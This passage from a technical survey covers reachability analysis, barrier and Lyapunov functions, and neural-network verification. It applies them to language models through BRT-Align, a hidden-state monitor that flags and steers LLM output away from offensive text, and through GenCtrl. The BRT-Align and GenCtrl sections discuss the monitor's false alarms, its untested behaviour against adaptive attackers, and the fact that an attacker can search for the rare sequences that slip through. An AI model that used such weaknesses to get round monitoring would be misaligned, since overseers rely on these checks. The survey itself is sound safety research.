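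V is the smallest safety margin h along the trajectory when the controller does as well as it can. The recoverable states are exactly those with V ≥ 0, from which some input keeps h at or above zero until T. The remaining states form the tube, and from them every input lets h become negative at some point. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) state this as a proposition in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* for inputs from closed, bounded and convex sets, where a best input always exists.

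Trying every input signal is impossible, but V at one moment determines V just before it. Over a short time δ, the lowest margin is either the present one or the lowest one from the next state onwards:

V(x, t) ≈ min{ h(x), max over u of V(x + δf(x, u), t + δ) }

If V is below h, the worst moment is still to come, and the best input keeps V constant. If V equals h, the worst moment is now, and some input keeps V from falling. Letting δ shrink to zero gives both cases in one equation:

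min{ h − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x)

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality. With a disturbance d, the maximum over u becomes a maximum over u of the minimum over d. V often has kinks where two strategies are equally good, and its gradient doesn't exist there. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which is still unique.

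### The two-variable example, solved exactly

In the example, h = 1 − q, and we can find V by hand. At any later time, q is a weighted sum of its starting value and the values p has taken since, all with positive weights. The lowest possible p therefore gives the lowest possible q at every moment, and the best input is full braking, u = −1. Solving the equations with this input gives

q(t) = 2(p − t) + 2 − (2p + 2 − q) e^(−t)

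where p and q on the right are the starting values. If 2p is above q, then q rises at first. It peaks when its rate of change, (2p + 2 − q) e^(−t) − 2, reaches zero, at time ln((2p + 2 − q)/2). At that moment q equals twice the current value of p, so

peak = 2(p − ln((2p + 2 − q)/2))

If 2p is at or below q, then q is already falling and its highest value is the present one.

From (1, 0.5), the peak is 0.88, so the state is recoverable, and V = 0.12 for any horizon long enough to include the peak. From (1.5, 0.5), the peak is 1.38, so the state is unrecoverable, although q is still well below its limit. Even under full braking, q crosses the limit after 0.25 units of time, so a tube computed for a horizon of 0.2 would not include this state.

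Setting the peak equal to 1 gives the boundary of the recoverable set for p above 1/2:

q = 2p + 2 − 2e^(p − 1/2)

At q = 0.5, the recoverable states extend to p = 1.13. The second-order barrier with both gains equal to 2 covers states only up to p = 0.75, and Breeden and Panagou's braking-distance formula covers them up to p = 0.96.

V is also smooth here, so it is an ordinary control barrier function that respects the input limit. At (1, 0.5), V falls at a rate of 0.857 × (1 + u), so full braking (u = −1) keeps it constant, as the equation requires. With a gain of 2, the filter built from V requires u ≤ −0.72, which is feasible, whereas the second-order filter required an infeasible u ≤ −1.25.

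### The cost of a grid

Few systems have a closed-form solution. The standard numerical method stores V at regularly spaced points and works backwards from the final time. With 100 points per coordinate, a system with two coordinates needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion, which takes 8 terabytes of memory for a single time step. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites exponential growth as the reason the classical method is limited to low-dimensional systems.

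One token's hidden vector in the small language model Qwen2-1.5B has 1,536 numbers. Even two grid points per coordinate would make about 10⁴⁶² points.

Some larger systems can be split into subsystems that are easier to analyze. Bansal and colleagues describe exact decompositions that handle a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover, because its subsystems share only a few variables. For linear systems, an optimization formula gives V at a single state without a grid. Neither method suits a transformer, which is nonlinear and whose weight matrices mix almost every coordinate with every other.

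### Barrier-value functions

Even where V is available, it is awkward to use as a safety filter. Wherever V equals h, the optimal input must not let h fall, however far the system is from danger. The usual remedy is not to override the controller until V is almost zero, and then to switch to the optimal input. Choi and colleagues point out that this tends to produce jerky motion and depends on an accurate gradient close to the boundary.

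Their alternative, the control barrier-value function, gives later margins more weight:

B(x, t) = the maximum over allowed inputs of the lowest e^(γ(s − t)) × h(x(s)) for s between t and T

Suppose that, under the best input, h falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 over one unit of time and then rises. V is the lowest margin, 0.2. With γ = 1, the margin of 0.2 is multiplied by e, which gives 0.54. This is larger than the present margin of 0.5, so B is 0.5, and the gradual approach to the boundary does not lower it. With γ = 0, B equals V.

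The weights are positive, so they can't change the sign of any margin. B is therefore nonnegative at exactly the recoverable states, for any gain γ. In the theory of second-order barriers, by contrast, changing the gain changes the certified set.

The equation for B has one extra term:

min{ h − B, ∂B/∂t + max over u of ∇B · f(x, u) + γB } = 0

Since the second part can't be negative, some allowed input always satisfies B' ≥ −γB, which is the barrier condition. For control-affine systems, the safety filter is again a quadratic program, and it has a solution at every state where B has a gradient. This removes the main weakness of hand-made barriers, which may require inputs that the actuators can't supply. However, computing B on a grid takes as much computation as computing V.

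In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, a car had to pass obstacles and reach a goal in a fixed time. The car reached the goal with a filter based on B for that period. With a filter based on V for an infinite horizon, it stayed safe but never reached the goal, because the filter excluded any state from which the car couldn't stay safe forever. A finite horizon suits a language model's forward pass, which ends after a known number of layers.

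Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend barrier functions to ones with kinks, such as h = 1 − |x|. They prove that these generalized barriers are exactly the barrier-value functions that do not change with time. These barriers are also exactly the continuous functions that guarantee a limit on how fast the state can approach the boundary. The pointwise maximum of two such barriers is also a barrier, so a designer can join two certified regions into one, but the pointwise minimum might not be, since the two barriers' conditions may conflict.

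### Propagating sets through a network

For a trained network with no control input, engineers usually analyze forward reachability, meaning which outputs are possible when the input varies slightly. Set propagation does this by passing a whole set of states through the layers. The exact set quickly becomes too complicated to store, so the method encloses it in a simpler shape.

The shape used to enclose the reachable set affects how tight the bound is. Suppose each layer rotates a two-dimensional state by 45°, and we enclose the result in an upright box after every layer. A square turned by 45° needs a box √2 times as wide, so after eight layers the box is 16 times too wide, even though the true set is back where it started. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Zonotopes, the shapes that result from applying a linear map to a box, avoid it for linear layers, but nonlinear layers still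 require some enlargement.

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2022) extends a network verifier to models that combine neural ODEs with ordinary layers. The guarantee is worst-case. If every state in the enclosure of the final set gets the correct label, so does every input in the starting set.

GoTube, which Gruenbacher and colleagues introduced in 2021, offers a probabilistic guarantee in exchange for covering longer times and larger starting sets. It simulates trajectories from points sampled on the surface of a starting ball and bounds how far the trajectories between them can stray. The resulting tube contains all trajectories from the ball with a probability the user chooses. GoTube computes the tube's radius at each time directly from the starting ball instead of from the previous enclosure, so enclosure errors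 don't accumulate.

Transformers are harder to analyze because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. Suppose two attention weights each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and both tokens contribute a value of 1. The weights sum to 1, so the result is always 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this constraint and gives a range of 0.4 to 1.6.

Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, reduced this loss by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input, which preserve some of the dependence. They verified text classifiers with up to three layers. Bonaert and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, reached 12 layers with a form of zonotope. Depth is a serious obstacle because the looseness compounds. If each layer makes the enclosure 1.5 times too wide, it is about 130 times too wide after 12 layers and about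 8 × 10¹⁶ times too wide after 96.

### Constraining only the last layer

Forward invariance requires the state to be safe at every depth, even in the middle layers, which produce no text. Reachability analysis can leave those layers unconstrained, because with set propagation we can compare only the final enclosure with the unsafe region.

The value function has a version for this too. If only the endpoint counts, we replace the lowest margin along the path with the final margin h(x(T)). The equation loses its first part and becomes

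∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) = 0

The states with negative V now form a backward reachable set instead of a tube. In the two-variable example, full braking from (1.5, 0.5) leaves q above 1 between times 0.25 and 1.50, but q falls to 0.39 by time 2. This starting state is therefore acceptable for a network whose output is the state at time 2, even though no filter could keep q ≤ 1 throughout from there. A barrier can allow almost as much freedom if its safe set starts large and shrinks with depth, as in Gadginmath and colleagues' method for generative models, but the designer then has to choose the schedule for shrinking it.

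### What survives when a network learns the value function

Because grids are impractical for large systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, samples states and times and penalizes the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The network would equal the true value function if the violation were zero everywhere, but training only makes it small at the sampled points, so the learned safe set may contain unsafe states.

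Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, extend the method to systems where no formula gives the best input, which is common when an input enters nonlinearly. A numerical solver must then find that input at every training point. They prove that training can treat the solver's answer as a constant, which avoids the computationally intensive step of differentiating through the solver.

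The method was tested on pursuit games with up to 50 state variables. In two dimensions, the volume of the learned tube was within 0.11% of that of a grid solution. No grid solution exists for the larger games, so the tests compared the predictions with simulations of the learned strategies from 2,048 starting states.

| State variables | Predicted safe, stayed safe | Predicted unsafe, became unsafe |
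|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 85.4% |

In 50 dimensions, 3.6% of the states predicted safe ended in capture. The game is easier than its size suggests because it consists of 25 separate pairs of players that don't affect one another's motion. The pursuers also followed the learned strategy, so pursuers with a better strategy might have made more captures.

Lin and Bansal turn such simulations into a statistical guarantee, for systems without a disturbance. They draw N random states from the learned safe set, simulate each one under the learned controller and count the failures k. The user chooses a tolerated fraction ε of unsafe states and a small probability β that the guarantee is wrong. If

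Σ (N choose i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

then, with confidence of at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. With no failures, the condition is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 36,800 successful simulations are enough. That number does not depend on the dimension of the state.

If there are too many failures, the designer can shrink the set by requiring V to exceed a positive threshold. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects its learned value functions this way. Tolerating a few failures can make the certified set larger. In Lin and Bansal's nine-dimensional test with three cars, lowering the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

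This guarantee holds on average over states drawn at random from the set. It gives no assurance about any particular state, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the bad 0.1%.

A worst-case guarantee can survive learning only if someone bounds the network's error everywhere. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a logic solver to search the whole region for a point where the network violates the equation by more than ε₂, or misses the correct final value by more than ε₁. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network near that point and search again. Once the solver proves that none exists, the learned value is within

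ε₁ + ε₂ × (T − t)

of the true one at every state. With ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, every state with a learned value above 0.03 is certainly safe. The solver has to reason about the entire network symbolically, and the paper's case study has only two state variables.

### BRT-Align

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply a learned value function to language models. Their method, BRT-Align, treats each decoding step as a time step. Like BarrierSteer, it uses the layer 20 vector for the latest token as the state. They assume the model always picks the most likely token, which makes the dynamics deterministic. The vector still doesn't contain everything that determines the next token, so they describe it as a partial observation.

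An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, gives the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus this probability. A network with two hidden layers learns to predict, from the current vector, the lowest value the margin will reach in the rest of the response.

Karnik and Bansal trained two versions. The tube version learns from a rule that passes the lowest later margin back to earlier tokens:

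V now = (1 − γ) × margin now + γ × min(margin now, V at the next token)

with γ = 0.99. The other version uses only the margin of the finished response, as a backward reachable set would. Suppose the margins of four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. If γ were exactly 1, the tube version's targets would be −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1. The endpoint version's targets would all be 0.1, so it would miss the offensive passage in the middle.

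Both versions learn a value that assumes no intervention, whereas the value function defined earlier assumes the best possible input. In the two-variable example, starting from (1, 0.5), q rises towards 2 if u stays at zero, so the value is −1 without control, compared with 0.12 with control. When BRT-Align's value is negative, the response is heading for offensive text, but intervention may still prevent it. Karnik and Bansal call harm "inevitable" at such states, which is correct only if the model continues without correction.

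That is the right quantity for a monitor. On Llama2-7B, the tube version flagged 98.5% of the responses that became offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. The endpoint version flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. SaP, the earlier method with learned linear constraints, flagged almost all responses, while RE-Control, which also learns a value function, flagged almost none.

False alarms would still be common in ordinary use. Without steering, about 14% of Llama's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that share and the rates above, roughly six in ten of the tube version's alarms would be false.

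The tube version also flags offensive responses earlier. On average across datasets, its first flag came at token 7.8 for Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 13.5 for the endpoint version, and at token 12.3 for the larger gpt-oss-20b, compared with 28.9. Karnik and Bansal report that the tube version anticipates offensive text by 7 to 10 tokens on average. A system could use that time to stop the response or call in a person.

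BRT-Align can also steer. It leaves the vector alone if the value is above a threshold. Otherwise it samples random changes to the vector, up to a maximum size R, and applies the one with the highest predicted value. The next table shows the results for the tube version. The first three columns of figures cover only prompts that produced an offensive response without steering, and give the percentage whose responses became inoffensive with steering. The last two columns cover all prompts.

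| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | All inoffensive, no steering | All inoffensive, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 67.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

BRT-Align did best on every model and was faster than both alternatives. Qwen took 0.79 seconds per response with BRT-Align, compared with 1.56 with SaP and 3.03 with RE-Control. The comparison probably favors BRT-Align somewhat, because Karnik and Bansal tuned BRT-Align and RE-Control for each model but ran SaP with its published settings. They also tuned on one of the three test sets.

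The corrections can be very large. BRT-Align looks for the highest value within the ball of radius R, rather than the smallest sufficient change. For Qwen, R was 100, while the longest layer-20 vector had a length of 80. In 1,536 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so if the samples are spread evenly, almost every correction to Qwen's vectors is longer than the vector it corrects.

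Changes of this size can make the text less coherent. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by the similarity between prompt and response, which was 0.47 for Qwen, compared with 0.56 under SaP. In one of their examples, Llama was completing a sentence that had turned to sexual violence. The steered version, which the classifier counts as a success, instead asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

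Large corrections also make the prediction less reliable, because the network learned from vectors the model produced without correction, and a corrected vector may be unlike any of them. Karnik and Bansal provide no sampling guarantee like Lin and Bansal's and no bound on the network's error, so the support for BRT-Align is its test results. They used the same offensive-language classifier to label the training data and to score the test outputs. They leave for future work other kinds of harm and attackers who adapt to the defence.

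### GenCtrl

All these methods assume that some input can move the model where the designer wants. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption without access to weights or hidden states. Each turn of a dialogue is a time step, the user's messages are the inputs, and a measurement such as a formality score between 0 and 1 summarizes each reply.

The reachable set for one opening prompt contains the measurements that some sequence of messages can produce. The controllable set contains those that are reachable from nearly every opening prompt. GenCtrl estimates both by sampling. It divides the measurements into N bins and draws m random message sequences. A bin that each sequence hits with probability at least p escapes all m of them with probability at most (1 − p)^m. To find every such bin with confidence 1 − δ, it is therefore enough that

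N × (1 − p)^m ≤ δ

provided that m is also at least N. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, 104 samples suffice.

To estimate the controllable set, GenCtrl repeats this for k opening prompts and keeps the bins that all of them reached. With k = 57, a value that fewer than 90% of prompts can reach has at most a 0.25% chance of passing all 57 independent checks. But all 57 reachable sets also have to be right, and if each were right with only 95% confidence, the combined confidence would be about 5%. Raising each to 99.95% takes 194 samples per prompt instead of 104 and brings the combined confidence to about 92%. GenCtrl chooses these settings automatically to minimize the total number of samples.

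Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given formality. After each reply, they told the model the story's formality score and whether it was too high or too low. They required a formality score to be reachable from at least 90% of opening prompts and set the overall confidence at 95%. Without examples in the request, none of the models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't.

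A model that can reach a value may still fail to produce it on request. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

The guarantee holds for any model, including one that samples its output at random, but only for the chosen distribution of prompts and messages. With two bins, safe and unsafe, about 3,700 random message sequences without an unsafe reply would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand sequences from that distribution produce one. The guarantee gives limited protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one sequence that works and can search for it.

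## Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov's method starts from a state where the system should settle, whereas barrier functions and reachability analysis start from a region the state should avoid. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892 to study whether a moving system returns to rest after a small disturbance. The method also produces invariant sets, so it can serve as a safety method.

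### A function that only falls

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a non-negative number, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The energy of a pendulum with friction is the classic example. Along every trajectory in some region around the target, V must satisfy

V' ≤ 0

If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, trajectories that stay in a closed and bounded part of the region converge to the target. Under the stronger condition V' ≤ −κV, with κ > 0, V decays at least exponentially, with V(t) ≤ V(0) e^(−κt).

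The states with V ≤ c form a sublevel set, which is forward invariant because V never rises. This holds for every c whose sublevel set lies in the region where V falls, so one function gives a family of nested invariant sets.

To compare this with a barrier, let h = c − V. The barrier condition becomes

V' ≤ α(c − V)

A Lyapunov function has to fall throughout the region, whereas the barrier condition requires V' ≤ 0 only on the boundary V = c and allows V to rise inside it. With c = 1/3 and a gain of 1, for instance, V may rise at a rate of up to 0.23 where V = 0.1.

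That extra requirement rules out many safe systems. In the two-variable example with u = 0, the set with p ≤ 1/2 and q ≤ 1 is invariant. From (0.4, 0), q rises towards 0.8, which is safe. But p never changes, so the state never reaches the origin, and no function can strictly decrease everywhere except at the origin. Neural networks usually don't converge to a single state either, because different inputs should lead to different final states.

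When the input is still open, the designer looks for a control Lyapunov function, which is a V for which some allowed input achieves V' ≤ −κV at every state. For a control-affine system the condition is

L_f V + L_g V × u ≤ −κV

This condition is linear in u, so it fits into the same quadratic program as a barrier condition. The Lyapunov condition is usually the soft constraint, as in Opt-ODENet.

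### The two-variable example

Suppose we choose the controller u = −p, which makes the system settle at (0, 0). We can look for a quadratic function V = ap² + bpq + cq². Its rate of change is

V' = (2b − 2a)p² + (4c − 2b)pq − 2cq²

If we ask for V' = −p² − q², the last term gives c = 1/2, the middle one b = 1 and the first a = 3/2. Therefore

V = 1.5p² + pq + 0.5q²

The largest certified set is the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside q ≤ 1. On the line q = 1, V equals 1.5p² + p + 0.5, which has a minimum of 1/3 at p = −1/3, so the certified set is V ≤ 1/3. In this set p lies between −0.58 and 0.58, so the controller stays within the earlier input limit of ±1.

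The set is small. At (0.8, 0.3), V is 1.245, so the certificate does not cover this state. But under u = −p, q follows (0.3 + 1.6t) e^(−t) and peaks at 0.71, well below the limit.

The controller is fine here, and a different V certifies the state. For V = p² + q²,

V' = −2(p − q)²

which is never positive. The largest sublevel set is the disc p² + q² ≤ 1, and (0.8, 0.3) is inside it with V = 0.73. This V doesn't fall on the line p = q, but 1.01p² + q² falls strictly everywhere except at the origin and still certifies the state.

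At q = 0.5, the first function certifies states up to p = 0.24, and the disc certifies states up to p = 0.87. The second-order barrier with both gains equal to 2 reached p = 0.75, and the true limit is p = 1.13 for inputs between −1 and 1.

Some safe states cannot be certified by any quadratic V. For example, from (1, 0.5), q peaks at 0.94 under u = −p, but no quadratic Lyapunov function for this controller certifies that state. The sublevel sets are also ellipses, while the safe set is unbounded. The disc therefore excludes (0, −5), although q rises towards zero from there.

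The highest value that q will take from the current state onward never rises along a trajectory, and it is at most 1 exactly at the states that stay safe under this controller. Using it as V therefore excludes no safe states, but computing it means solving the reachability problem. Barrier Lyapunov functions instead use a V that grows without bound as the state approaches the limit.

### Training a network to settle on the right answer

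Engineers normally start with a system and search for a function V that decreases along its trajectories. For neural ODEs, *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) instead fixes V and trains the network until V decreases.

For image classification, V is the loss the network would have if it stopped at its current state. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. At each sampled state, training penalizes

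max(0, ∇V · f + κV)

which is zero wherever V falls fast enough. If the penalty is zero at every state and depth time for a training example, the loss at the final time 1 is at most e^(−κ) times the initial loss.

Suppose the network starts by giving ten classes equal probability, so the initial loss is ln 10, or 2.30. The correct label is certain to have the highest probability if that probability exceeds 1/2, which means a loss below ln 2, or 0.69. Any κ above 1.2 brings the loss below this level. With 100 classes, κ has to exceed 1.9.

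Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also prove that the classification survives a small change to the image. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, it is enough that

final loss + (L × ε/κ) × (1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ ln 2

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the model. The more accurate the network is on the original image, the more room is left for the perturbation.

V depends on the correct label, which is available during training but not when the network is in use. LyaNet therefore can't enforce the condition at run time, whereas a barrier filter can, and its convergence theorem covers only the training examples. Whether the network converges the same way on new images has to be tested experimentally.

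Because the condition applies to each state separately, training doesn't have to solve the differential equation. It can pick states at random, and 500 samples were enough even for states with 100 numbers. With hundreds of thousands of numbers, random states almost never fall near the ones the network visits. For such models, LyaNet follows actual trajectories and penalizes violations of

next V ≤ (1 − κ) × current V

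which has the same form as the discrete barrier condition.

On CIFAR-10, LyaNet had a test error of 17.2%, compared with 18.5% for the same neural ODE with standard training. The researchers also attacked both with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss. With changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the error was 59.0% for LyaNet and 75.7% for the standard neural ODE. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 46.3% and 77.9%. The trajectory-based version showed no such benefit under this attack. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 91.0%, compared with 88.8% for its counterpart with standard training.

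### Stability and obfuscated gradients

PGD needs accurate gradients to work well, and neural ODEs can distort them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found this problem in a network they had designed to be stable.

The design, called SONet, pairs each weight matrix with the negative of its transpose. Without the nonlinear activation, such a system only rotates the state, so the squared length of the state stays constant. A little damping makes it shrink. The paper proves that with damping and a strictly increasing activation, a sufficiently small change in the input causes only a small change in the state, however long the system runs. The theorem doesn't specify how small the input change must be, and the experiments normally set the damping to zero.

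The results looked excellent at first. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The second network is an ordinary residual network with only its first layer replaced by the stable design. The third is an ordinary residual network trained on attacked images, a standard defence that usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Clean images | PGD | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
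| Stable first layer only | 91.57 | 62.35 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Trained on attacked images | 76.29 | 45.24 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The CW attack uses a different loss with more reliable gradients. SPSA uses the network's outputs to estimate which way to move, so it needs no gradients from the network. Both succeed against the stable networks far more often than PGD does.

Huang and colleagues traced the difference to the numerical solver. An adaptive solver's step sizes depend on the state, so they change when the attacker changes the image, which disturbs the gradients PGD relies on. With fixed-step solvers, PGD reduced the accuracy of the stable first-layer design to 0%. The accuracy of a neural ODE without the stable design also fell, from 42.69% with an adaptive solver to 0% with fixed steps. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the solver rather than from Lyapunov stability.

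LyaNet's published tests used only PGD, so on their own they are weak evidence of robustness. A proof covering every small change to the image would be conclusive, because it doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### Checking the boundary between samples

*FI-ODE* extends LyaNet's training method to make such proofs possible. The designer picks a function V and a level c, trains the network so that V falls, and then proves that the set V ≤ c is forward invariant. To allow for errors of size up to ε in the network's input or in the parameters of a physical system, the proof requires

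V' ≤ −ε × L_V × L_f wherever V = c

L_V and L_f limit how quickly V changes with the state and how quickly the dynamics change with the uncertain quantity.

The condition applies only on the boundary of the set. The proof sets h = c − V and uses Nagumo's theorem, so the result is a barrier certificate for a network trained with a Lyapunov loss. It does not show that V decreases inside the set. Training also concentrates samples where the proof requires them, on the boundary for control problems and inside the chosen set for images.

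Checking a condition at a finite number of sample points does not alone prove that it holds on the whole boundary. *FI-ODE* therefore places the samples so that every boundary point is within a known distance of a sample point, then bounds how much V' can change over that distance.

In the two-variable example, V' = −p² − q² is at most −0.195 on the boundary V = 1/3 of the first certified set, and it changes by at most 2.13 per unit of distance. Checking samples therefore proves that V' is negative everywhere on the boundary if every boundary point is within 0.09 of a sample. The boundary is an ellipse with a perimeter of about 4.9, so 28 evenly spaced samples are enough. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

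A good bound on the change in V' is harder to get for a neural network. *FI-ODE* uses CROWN, a tool that encloses a network's output between two linear functions. CROWN is a form of set propagation, but here it bounds the rate of change near one sample and doesn't follow the state through time, so the enclosures don't widen along a trajectory.

The main test was a simulated segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without constant correction. Its state is its tilt angle, speed and rate of tilt. Training adjusted a small network that controlled the segway together with a quadratic V. The aim was to keep the state in the set where V is at most 0.15, even if each of the 11 physical parameters was off by up to 2%. The researchers used an optimizer to find 1,000 starting states and parameter errors that were as difficult as possible. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed in the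 set and whether the proof succeeded.

| Training | Exact parameters | Worst errors found | Proof, exact | Proof, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.0 | 50.4 | No | No |
| LyaNet | 90.2 | 52.6 | No | No |
| LyaNet, boundary samples | 100 | 68.9 | Yes | No |
| LyaNet, adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | Yes | No |
| FI-ODE (both additions) | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters most because the proof covers all states in the set and all parameter errors within 2%, not only the 1,000 runs. Certifying the controller took 3.1 seconds for exact parameters and about 55 minutes for uncertain ones, with only three state variables. Training on boundary samples also made a large difference, since training on uniformly chosen states, as in LyaNet, did not produce a controller that could be certified even for exact parameters.

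For images, the state is a list of class probabilities, and a built-in barrier filter keeps them non-negative and summing to one. Every run starts with equal probabilities, on the boundary between all the classes. The image stays fixed and determines how the state moves. V equals 1 minus the margin, which is the correct class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, so V = 1 on the boundary.

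The researchers restricted the network's layers so that L_f is 1, and L_V is √2. Certifying an image against any change of Euclidean length up to 0.141 therefore requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary. When the true label is unknown, a user could run the same check with the predicted class. Passing it would show that no such change alters the prediction, though the prediction could still be wrong.

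The results on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

| Training | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet, restricted layers | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| LyaNet, boundary-focused samples | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| FI-ODE (both additions) | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The attack was AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. FI-ODE's true accuracy against the worst possible change is between 42.27% and 67.45%, because some images that resisted every attack may be robust even though the method can't prove it. The increase from 16.81% to over 41% shows that Lyapunov training can produce robustness that doesn't depend on obfuscated gradients. The model in the third row did best under attack but has no certified images, so a high score in such tests is little evidence of what can be proved.

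The limitation is again the number of samples required. With ten classes, covering the boundary took 41 million points. A simpler bound than CROWN cut the computation from 240 seconds to 2.8 but certified only 33.46% of images. The simpler bound certified 27.40% with 5.5 million points and none with 367,000. A language model's state has far too many dimensions for this kind of sampling.

### Consensus in transformers

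Researchers have also studied stability in transformers, where convergence has a different meaning. The token vectors approach one another, a result known as consensus.

The earlier example of two tokens on a circle shows why. Suppose the first token stays at angle θ and the last one moves according to φ' = ½ sin(θ − φ). A natural Lyapunov function is

V = 1 − cos(θ − φ)

The Lyapunov function is zero when the two tokens, at angles θ and φ, coincide. Its rate of change is −½ sin²(θ − φ), which is never positive. The tokens therefore converge unless they start exactly opposite each other. If they start 90° apart, they are less than 6° apart after 6 units of time.

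If the first token sits at angle 0, where the toxicity classifier in that example gives its lowest score, the last token moves towards it and its toxicity score never rises. The output is safe without any filter, but it is nearly the same for every prompt. If the first token sits at 90° instead, the last token crosses the 60° limit as it moves towards it. A small V means only that the tokens are similar, so consensus is safe only if they converge to a safe angle.

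Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada analysed this convergence mathematically in *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers* (2024) and *Consensus Is All You Get* (2025). They found that tokens converge to each other under several sets of assumptions. For models in which tokens receive information only from earlier ones, the proof treats the tokens in order. The first token moves independently, the second settles relative to the first, and so on.

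Where the tokens meet depends on the value matrix, the learned matrix that transforms a token's vector before attention averages it. If there is one attention head and this matrix is symmetric and the same in every layer, the tokens settle along its principal eigenvector, the direction it stretches most. If the matrix changes with depth, this direction changes too, and the tokens move with it as a cluster. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that the cluster's size depends on how fast the direction changes.

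The tokens do not necessarily converge to a single point. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) prove that they converge to one point from almost every starting position when the value matrix is the identity, regardless of which matrices determine the attention scores. For a value matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues, they conjecture that tokens gather at two opposite points along the principal eigenvector.

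A short calculation shows how the second cluster can survive. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and the first token has settled at one end of the principal direction. The second token is stable at the other end if more than two-thirds of its attention is on itself. With less, it is pulled toward the first token until the two meet.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) partly proves the conjecture and extends it to weights that change with depth. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) finds that consensus also occurs when the state updates in discrete steps, as in a real transformer, and again along the principal eigenvector. In one of its simulations, ten tokens in two opposite clusters returned to their positions after a tiny perturbation, but a larger one caused two tokens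 to move to the other side, leaving a single cluster.

All these results describe what happens as depth grows without limit, and full convergence can take a very long time. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle, which formed seven clusters by time 150. The clusters had barely moved by time 500, although by the theorem they eventually merge into one. Since time represents depth, these long-lived clusters are probably more relevant to actual models than the final state.

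To test whether complete language models also converge, *Consensus Is All You Get* repeatedly fed the final token vectors of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B back into the first layer. It measured 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the first token and every token, including the first itself. For two tokens, this is half of the V above. Averaged over 100 prompts of 200 random tokens, this value fell to zero with both trained and random weights, and with and without the feedforward parts.

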